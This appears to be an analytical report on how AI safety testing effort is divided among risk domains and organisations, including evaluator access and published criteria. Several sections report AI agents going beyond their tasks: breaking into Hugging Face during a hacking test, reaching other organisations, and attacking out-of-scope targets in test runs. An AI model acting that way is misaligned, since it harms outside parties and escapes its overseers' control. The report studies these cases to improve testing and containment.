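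OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. An advantage of this measure is that testers don't have to persuade a model to attempt a dangerous task. But it doesn't show which dangerous abilities the model has or what it tends to do with them. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have published a value for the threshold.

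The proposal also treats good behaviour as only limited evidence of safety. OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow people's intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded their understanding. If that is right, testers will eventually be unable to clear models using propensity tests, as has already happened with capability tests, and will need to put more effort into checking whether monitoring works. For now, this is one company's proposal, which it has asked other developers to adopt.

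### The agent incidents of 2026

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The break-in required a capable model, a tendency to go beyond the task and a gap in the test environment's isolation. It is therefore evidence about all three, and it could justify putting more effort into isolation as easily as into propensity tests. OpenAI concluded that it can't rely on isolation alone to restrain highly capable models.

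The incident is also evidence about misuse, because if agents can break into a real company's systems without being told to, a criminal using the same model with weak safeguards could presumably direct them at other companies. The incident should therefore raise estimates of both risks, and it affects their total more than the division between them.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed models reaching real organisations during evaluations. These cases aren't fully independent evidence, though, because ITPro attributes misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the same outside testing firm.

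The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has provided counts with a known number of runs, which are more useful for allocating effort. In one set of tests, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 14%). That rate is far too high to ignore, but it applies to the institute's test conditions and may not hold for ordinary office work.

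The institute also tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra carried out attacks on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may reflect greater skill as well as greater propensity, because only attacks that work count as complete. If both models started such attacks equally often and Astra always succeeded, Sol would have succeeded about a fifth of the time. Astra is more dangerous either way, but the remedy might differ, because training a model to stay within its task addresses propensity, while stronger isolation is the better response to growing skill.

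### Whether one striking event is a good guide

A single event shows that something can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens. If a year of testing produces one serious incident, the true rate could plausibly be as low as one every 40 years or as high as five or six a year. A team that moved half its budget because of the Hugging Face break-in would be relying on an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of more than 200.

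Counting more incidents helps only if they are comparable. According to ITPro, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The alleged number doesn't give a rate without the total number of runs and a common definition. A developer that improves its monitoring will also find more incidents, and would seem more dangerous than a rival that monitors little.

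Letting incidents set the budget would also favour risks that produce frequent, visible failures. Loss of control produces small failures that staff can record and study, whereas a novice who planned a biological attack and gave up would probably leave no record. The incidents are a good reason to test agents' behaviour more, but the lack of a comparable incident in biology does not justify testing it less.

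A practical reason to give loss of control some priority anyway is that a containment failure can stop other testing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code, pausing that work while saying that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delay. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations for several weeks. A team that wants to keep testing for misuse therefore needs reliable containment first.

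### Dividing a budget

No developer seems to have published how it divides safety staff or test runs between misuse and loss of control. The closest public figures come from the European Union's contracts. Of the €6.8 million for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, €1.8 million, or about 26%, goes to loss of control. Weapons receive the same amount, which suggests the EU was spreading the money fairly evenly more than calculating risk. The contracts also predate the incidents of 2026.

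OpenAI's newer arrangements with outside evaluators lean toward loss of control. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of the four arrangements focuses mainly on biological or cyber misuse. They aren't evidence that OpenAI spends most of its own effort on loss of control, since other organisations test its models for misuse and these agreements are only a first phase.

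Without better figures, a team can start from what it already knows about a model. If the model might still be too weak to do harm, the team should test its capabilities first, because finding that it lacks them could settle the question for both misuse and loss of control. If the model is clearly capable of harm, the time is better spent testing its propensities, its safeguards, and whether it reaches the next capability threshold.

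Measuring propensity isn't always the best use of the effort set aside for loss of control. In the first example, cutting the proportion of oversteps that the safeguards miss from 1% to 0.5% halves the number of incidents, whatever the model's propensity. A developer that can't measure a rare tendency precisely may do better to spend the next month on containment and use its propensity tests mainly to choose between versions of a model.

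The order of the tests can matter more than the time given to each. A biology trial may finish shortly before release and still prevent misuse, provided the model stays inside the company until then. A study of whether an agent exceeds its authority comes too late if it finishes after staff have given the agent access to internal systems. A team could therefore devote more than half of its specialist time to misuse and still have to complete its first loss-of-control tests months before it finishes its misuse tests.

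## Dividing domains among developers, governments and outside evaluators

A team that divides its time sensibly can still waste some of it if another organisation is running the same study. Developers, governments and outside evaluators have different strengths, which ought to help them avoid this duplication. A developer has access to the model throughout training, the compute to test it thoroughly, and records of how it behaves in daily work. A government has classified knowledge and can pass laws. An outside evaluator has less to gain from a release than the developer does, and often knows one risk in great depth.

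### Comparative advantage

An organisation has a comparative advantage in a domain if it would have to give up less other testing to study that domain than another organisation would, even if it isn't the best at studying it. In the invented example below, the developer has time for two studies, while a government institute and an outside evaluator have time for one each. Each percentage is the chance that a study by that organisation catches the danger in time.

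| Domain | Deaths prevented if a study catches the danger | Developer | Government | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Cyberattack | 80 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Loss of control | 60 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Nuclear weapons | 50 | 10% | 60% | 0% |

Suppose each organisation picks the studies with the highest expected benefit, as if it were the only tester. All three test biology, the developer also tests cyberattack, and nobody tests loss of control or nuclear weapons. If the biology studies miss the danger independently of one another, at least one of the three catches it 97% of the time. The four studies together prevent 153 deaths on average.

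The best plan assigns cyberattack and loss of control to the developer, biology to the evaluator and nuclear weapons to the government. It prevents 192 deaths, a quarter more, with the same number of studies. The developer is better than the evaluator in every domain, but it should still leave biology to the evaluator, which is nearly as good there and much worse at loss of control.

The three could reach this plan without a central planner if they published their intentions and revised them in turn. The government's biology study prevents only three more deaths than the other two would without it, so the government would switch to nuclear weapons, where it would prevent 30. The developer's biology study would then prevent 24 more deaths, but a loss-of-control study would prevent 36, so the developer would switch too. In practice, organisations know much less than this about each other's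 plans.

### Who covers what

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to choosing domains by comparative advantage. Its May 2025 *Our Research Agenda* gives three factors: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed body is the best one to deliver the solution. AISI lists six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (including chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It doesn't say how it weighs the factors against each other, and it withholds part of its programme because the work is sensitive.

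In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also seems to focus on national security. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra describes building up federal capacity to test AI models for national security vulnerabilities at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. The contracts described earlier show the European Union's choices.

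Outside evaluators mostly specialize by subject and don't rank subjects against each other. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns loss of control through scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments for work that includes studying autonomous abilities, tracking AI self-improvement, evaluating monitoring and investigating incidents. SecureBio works on biology, and Irregular works on hacking ability. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, studies rogue agents, child safety and manipulation.

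Developers also choose risk domains for outside evaluators to examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as areas for independent evaluation. All except scheming correspond to the company's Tracked Categories.

| Domain | Developers | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU contracts | Outside evaluators | Result |
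|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic | Yes | Yes, jointly with AISI | Yes | Irregular | Duplicated |
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic | Yes | Contract with SecureBio | Yes | SecureBio, Active Site | Duplicated, partly through one supplier |
| Loss of control | OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic | Yes | Not established | Yes | Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research, Transluce | Duplicated |
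| AI self-improvement | OpenAI, Anthropic | Not a separate domain | Not established | Not a separate contract | METR | Thin outside the developers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Anthropic; OpenAI as research | Not listed | Not established | Part of the weapons contract | None known | Thin, and needs cleared staff |
| Manipulation | OpenAI, outside its main list | Yes | Not established | Yes | Transluce | Mostly governments |
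| Fraud and other crime | Other safety work | Yes | Not established | Not listed | None known | AISI nearly alone |
| Social effects, such as discrimination | Nvidia, for discrimination | Yes | Not established | Yes | None known | Mostly governments |

The CAISI column rests on what its partners have published, so "not established" doesn't indicate a gap.

Cyberattack is the most heavily covered domain. By the end of October 2026, AISI had published at least eight posts that year on tests of hacking ability and two on chemistry and biology. These counts are a poor measure of effort, because AISI keeps most of its work on dual-use science private. In biology, duplicate testing may be less useful than it looks, because several columns include evaluations that rely partly on SecureBio and may miss the same dangers.

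AI self-improvement is the most worrying of the thinly assessed domains. The best evidence about it is how much of a developer's own research its models do, which only the developer can observe. It is also the domain where a developer has most to lose from a finding that it should slow down. METR has taken on some of this work. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers that section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For the review, METR had access to passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

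Some of the other gaps are easier to defend. Testing a model before release reveals little about unemployment or discrimination across a whole economy, so it makes sense for governments to study these harms. Crime is a natural subject for AISI because the institute can draw on the British government's experts in serious crime, whom a laboratory can't hire.

The table also doesn't show when testing happens. A domain can have several testers and still have only the developer watching when the danger is greatest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its public release. By then, a model might already have tampered with its successor or, as in the Hugging Face break-in, attacked another company.

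### When a second test is worth having

The argument for specialising is that experts are scarce and repeated tests bring diminishing returns. In the example, once the developer has tested biology, a second study by the evaluator raises the deaths prevented from 80 to 94. That gain of 14 is slightly more than the 12 deaths the evaluator would prevent by studying loss of control, where it is weak, but most of its effort in biology goes into confirming what the developer already knows.

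This calculation assumes the developer will act on its own results. If staff under pressure to release a model dismiss a quarter of the alarms, the developer's study effectively catches the danger 60% of the time instead of 80%. The outside study then prevents 28 more deaths instead of 14. It is worth more because the outside staff have different incentives, even if they are no more skilled. But if the evaluator repeats the developer's question set and misses the same dangers, the outside study adds little beyond a check on the developer's honesty.

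Outside evaluators can also overlap with a developer's work by reviewing its methods, which takes less effort than running separate tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It says their advice changed the final procedure. A review like this can find a bad assumption, but the reviewers still depend on the developer's data, so only a separate test can address the concern that the developer chose convenient data.

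Two evaluators can also run a test together. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, and in 2024 they jointly tested an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model before release. A joint test takes less effort than two separate tests and gives both governments a result they trust, but any mistake in its design affects both.

Duplicate testing is most justified where a developer would lose most from a bad result and the second tester uses its own methods. Bad results on self-improvement or loss of control would hurt a developer more than bad results on fraud. Routine question sets don't need several full repetitions, because outsiders can check them by rerunning a sample.

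### Embedded evaluators, the accord and audit laws

Outside testing began informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as pilots of informal procedures, and calls for formal arrangements with commitments on access. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, with access like an employee's.

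Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that it had started giving a METR team this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is excessive.

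UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic has three levels of access and that METR is the only organisation at the top. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Secrecy is easier to justify in biology, because a detailed report could help an attacker. Even so, the public will learn more from outsiders about Anthropic's loss-of-control risks than about its biological ones, regardless of which risks are larger.

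The four OpenAI pilots described in the previous section all concern alignment and safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's.

In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). State law goes further, with an auditor registry in California and annual audits in Illinois from 2028. A legal duty to have an auditor makes outside scrutiny depend less on a company's goodwill, but it doesn't by itself determine which dangers the auditor examines. Federal law could override state laws. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced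 significant parts of state law.

### Who decides the scope

An evaluator can control how it tests without controlling what it tests. OpenAI's terms for METR, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let METR set its own priorities "within the selected run", so METR decides depth and order while the agreement with OpenAI fixes the scope. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also published the areas it wanted assessors to work on, along with principles that include time to fix problems before publication.

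The clearest evidence that limited access has narrowed an assessment comes from OpenAI. In October, METR proposed a method for finding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. METR therefore got less than it thought necessary, though a first pilot could reasonably start smaller.

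Other restrictions affect which problems evaluators are likely to notice:

- Apollo Research's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because it is unfavourable.
- Apollo can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees reveal an evaluator's blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships.
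- Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public knows least about.

Limited time has a similar effect. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than people's.

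Apollo's general approach is for evaluators to try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, which makes an assessment specific and hard to evade. But if a developer makes no claim about a domain, evaluators have nothing to test there. They could avoid this by first asking which claims are missing.

Payment is the more familiar worry, but there is less evidence about its effects. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and says that some decline. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic's own requirements rule out evaluators that depend on it financially,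 and a group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

No published case seems to show an evaluator dropping a subject because of who paid. Control over access seems to matter more, since Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI but still works within limits that OpenAI sets. Governments also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, as AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. They don't need developers to grant access to models that anyone can download. In 2026, AISI compared the hacking ability of such open models with that of the leading closed ones.

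Pressure on a developer's staff could narrow the scope of outside evaluations without any contract recording it. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may hear less from staff and have fewer ideas about where to look, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

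Evaluators' records should provide the best evidence of whether developers are narrowing the scope of outside tests. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If every evaluator published this information, outsiders could compare refusals across domains and see whether developers were steering tests away from particular dangers.

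## Whether the published criteria explain which domains get tested

Outside evaluators mostly test what developers agree to let them test, so it matters how developers chose their own domains. OpenAI and Meta present their lists as the result of applying criteria. But a company could also write criteria to justify a list it already had, or take its list from rivals and regulators and add the reasons later.

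### Three explanations

Each explanation makes different predictions:

- If the criteria select the domains, people who apply them without seeing the company's list should end up with nearly the same list. The company should also be able to name the criterion that each excluded domain fails.
- If the criteria justify a list the company already held, the list should be older than the criteria. The company should also read the criteria generously for domains it wants to keep and strictly for the others.
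- If peers and law set the list, companies with very different methods should have similar lists, and a list should change soon after a rival's policy or a regulation does.

All three could be partly true of the same company. OpenAI's history gives some support to the idea that the list of domains came before the criteria. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company's original framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, "unknown unknowns" (dangers nobody had yet identified), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When OpenAI introduced its five criteria in April 2025, all three domains on the new main list came from that original set. But the criteria also removed several domains, which criteria written purely for show would not have done.

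### Applying OpenAI's criteria to six domains

The next table applies the five criteria to six domains as they stood in April 2025. The judgements are rough, and "arguable" means the answer depends on how someone reads the criterion.

| Domain | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Result | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes | In | Tracked |
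| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in scale and cost | Yes | In | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Unsettled | Tracked |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Not without classified access | Yes | Yes, for new actors | Yes | Out | Research |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes, in scale and cost | Arguable | Unsettled | On neither list |
| Autonomous replication | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Unsettled | Research |

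The criteria settle three of the six cases, and OpenAI's decisions match all three. The other three could each be included or excluded, so the criteria narrow 64 possible lists to eight. Something else must have determined which of those eight OpenAI chose.

The main difficulty is whether indirect harm counts. Self-improvement kills nobody by itself, and persuasion and replication do harm only through what people or systems do next. All three have a severe threat model if indirect harm counts, and none does otherwise. Self-improvement meets OpenAI's criteria only if it does count.

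The company can still leave out replication without contradicting its criteria, because it considered the threat models too immature. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing RepliBench, a new benchmark for replication, and a report on it that week showing models coming close to being able to replicate.

Persuasion is harder to exclude consistently. Immature tests can't be the reason, because OpenAI had been assessing its models for persuasion before release until it stopped, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Persuasion must therefore fail on severity or on speed and permanence, criteria that OpenAI read generously for self-improvement. The justification explanation predicts this uneven reading. The best defence is that self-improvement could shorten the warning time for every other danger, and persuasion probably wouldn't. That is a good reason to treat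 them differently, but it isn't one of the five criteria.

### Persuasion and OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI gave several reasons for dropping persuasion. It already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it would keep studying how persuasive its models were and investigating influence operations. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling where digital content comes from. It said the framework covers only harms that meet a specific definition of severe, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

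OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. The mention of severe harms suggests severity, but the only technical explanation Mowshowitz could find was the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that preparing for a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it starts, but he objects that very strong persuasion could become irreversible because its victims would no longer want to reverse it. He cites OpenAI's former Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Few people would call the effects of such a model remediable. The objection is weaker for the models of 2025, which were well short of that threshold, but a preparedness policy is supposed to cover future models too.

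Goldman and Kahn quote critics who had other concerns. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detects AI-made fakes, thought that downgrading the risk was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying that the risk is ambiguous and hard to evaluate before release and that terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it. The difficulty of evaluating the risk concerns its measurability, which was not the reason OpenAI gave.

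Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed manipulation again, in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It wrote that framework to meet legal duties but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

| Domain | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Listed, with three risk tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Listed, with three risk tiers |
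| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Listed with the other weapons, but the upper tiers name only biological and chemical threats |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control, and the only part whose tiers OpenAI doesn't call exploratory |
| Autonomous replication | Research | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | On neither list | Listed, with no published tiers |

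OpenAI's newer list is longer, but its firmest commitments still concern the same three domains, so the depth of assessment has hardly changed.

The longer list seems to come from the European Union's code of practice. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) gives the code's four main systemic risks as harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI lists the same four. California's law doesn't cover manipulation, so the European code is the likelier reason that manipulation returned.

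The timing fits too. When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft of the code had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final version, published that July, named manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI could have had its own reasons for both decisions, and two changes are too few to establish a pattern.

OpenAI can also defend having two lists. The legal list defines severe harm more broadly, so the same method could put manipulation on that list but not the other. Manipulation can qualify mainly because the legal definition isn't limited to the amounts it states. Those amounts are lower than the other list's, but an influence operation would still rarely reach them.

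Adding manipulation to the list didn't lead to much testing, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better. The code requires measurable tiers, which OpenAI may have defined in the fuller document that the published framework summarises, but outsiders can't tell. A law can therefore apparently put a domain on a list without determining how much work anyone does on it.

### Outside ratings of twelve companies

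If companies used criteria to choose which domains to test, those with better methods for setting priorities should have noticeably different lists from those with none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allows a rough check of this. Its SaferAI raters scored twelve companies' published policies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary practice). One researcher scored each section first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

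One item covers whether a company assigns a severity and a probability to each risk scenario, publishes them, and focuses on the scenarios where the two combined are highest. Two other items cover which risks a company includes and how well it justifies leaving others out.

| Company | Prioritises severe and probable risks | Covers the main known risks | Justifies its exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
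| Cohere | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The median score for setting priorities is 17.5%. Six companies have the same coverage score, 25%, although their scores for setting priorities range from 0% to 50%. The coverage scale is coarse, so companies with equal scores can monitor different domains, but their lists are not very different. Most of the twelve companies monitor two to four domains from the same small set: cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. How a company sets priorities seems to have little effect on which domains it monitors.

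Cohere is the clearest exception. It assesses the likelihood and severity of harms, rates them from low to very high, and covers far fewer of the standard risks than the others. But it rejected nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because it considered the research on them immature, not because it had rated them unlikely or mild. Nvidia multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but the raters found no link between its formula and specific risk scenarios.

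OpenAI scored 50% for justifying exclusions, the highest score on that item, which counts in favour of the selection explanation. But the raters say that neither OpenAI nor Meta explains why the excluded categories fail its published criteria.

Companies can also apply criteria only to domains that someone has proposed. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on having a process for finding new domains before release. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about OpenAI, which removed "unknown unknowns" from its framework and now plans to revise the document once a new danger becomes known.

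These scores have limits beyond covering only published documents. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the raters assessed. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, though G42's score of 10% for setting priorities doesn't suggest favouritism. The prioritisation item counts for only 0.6% of a company's overall score, so a company could greatly improve its reasons for choosing domains and barely move in the rankings.

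### Two audits of what gets tested

Audits of actual tests can show whether a company's testing effort matches its list of what it intends to test. Prandi and colleagues examined 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, chosen mainly from those that leading developers report. A language model labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies in the European code that the question could help assess. The team checked the labels against human experts' labels on 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

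| What the question could help to assess | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading oversight, self-replication or AI research | 0 |

Only about one question in 11,000 concerned the weapons that nearly every safety framework ranks near the top. This is weak evidence that companies ignore their own priorities, because the sample consists of general benchmarks and excludes SecureBio's questions, which OpenAI and Anthropic use. Question counts are also a poor measure of effort, since the laboratory trial in biology took thousands of hours and would add nothing to this total.

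The counts overstate some domains as well. Prandi and colleagues conclude that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, mostly because they count bias and making things up as parts of it. Only 0.3% test manipulation itself, and many of the questions about making things up are ordinary exam questions that a model might answer wrongly.

The audit shows that the tests everyone runs on every model are the ones researchers found easy to write and score years ago. Published criteria had no influence on them. A developer that wants evidence on severe risks has to build or buy separate tests, so its choice of domains matters more.

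*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines harms that mostly fall outside the safety frameworks, such as bias, privacy loss and environmental damage. It scores 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. On a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result), developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

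Some of that gap comes from how the team gathered the sources. It searched for third-party work on each subject, so nearly every source it found covered the subject in some way, while a developer's release report scores zero on any subject it leaves out. The scores also measure disclosure, so they miss any tests that a developer runs but doesn't publish.

OpenAI's or Meta's criteria would explain the low scores for social harms, because most of these harms aren't severe as the companies define it. But the criteria don't explain why reporting declined over time, since nothing suggests that these harms had become smaller. Meta reported its evaluations of bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study, and developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

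Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers, and their answers suggest that outside pressure affects what gets tested. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Several said that offensive content gets much more attention because it threatens a company's reputation.

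The study drew on only ten interviews and left out biosecurity and similar domains, so it can't establish why companies test for weapons. It does suggest that customers and reputation are sources of pressure, in addition to peers and law.

### Copying and independent agreement

Safety frameworks may be similar because companies copied one another. Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. All twelve companies in the SaferAI ratings had made the same commitment to publish a framework, dating from a 2024 summit in Seoul. OpenAI's criteria borrow heavily from Meta's, and its governance framework draws on a proposal by METR and on industry practice.

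Copying reduces how much the agreement between lists proves, though it doesn't make a list wrong. Several groups may have reached the same sound answer independently, and a company that finds good work elsewhere should use it. Suppose a competent group would include biology 90% of the time if it belonged on the list and 50% of the time if it didn't. Each independent group that includes it then raises the odds that it belongs by a factor of 1.8. Twelve independent groups would raise the odds more than a thousandfold, but twelve groups that all copied one source would raise them by a factor of only 1.8 in total.

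Agreement from people who used different methods is therefore stronger evidence. The 272 experts in the Delphi survey ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks and put false information in their top five. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which groups risks by their impact, finds that current pressure is greatest in criminal misuse, attacks on critical systems and the integrity of information. Both sources support the domains that nearly all the companies share, but they also rank false information highly, which most of the companies leave out.

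The groups may disagree about false information because they asked different questions. The companies ask which harms could be catastrophic and need preparation before release, and a minimum severity threshold excludes most false information by design. The criteria would then explain the omission after all, at least at companies that have them. But most of the twelve companies publish no such criteria, and they omit false information too.

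A company could easily test how much its criteria determine its list of domains. It could give the criteria to people who haven't seen the list, ask them to judge a long set of candidates, such as the 24 domains in the Delphi survey, and publish every answer, including the rejections. If independent judges mostly reproduced the company's list, that would be good evidence for the selection explanation. If they split evenly on persuasion or autonomous replication, the company would need to give another reason for its choice.
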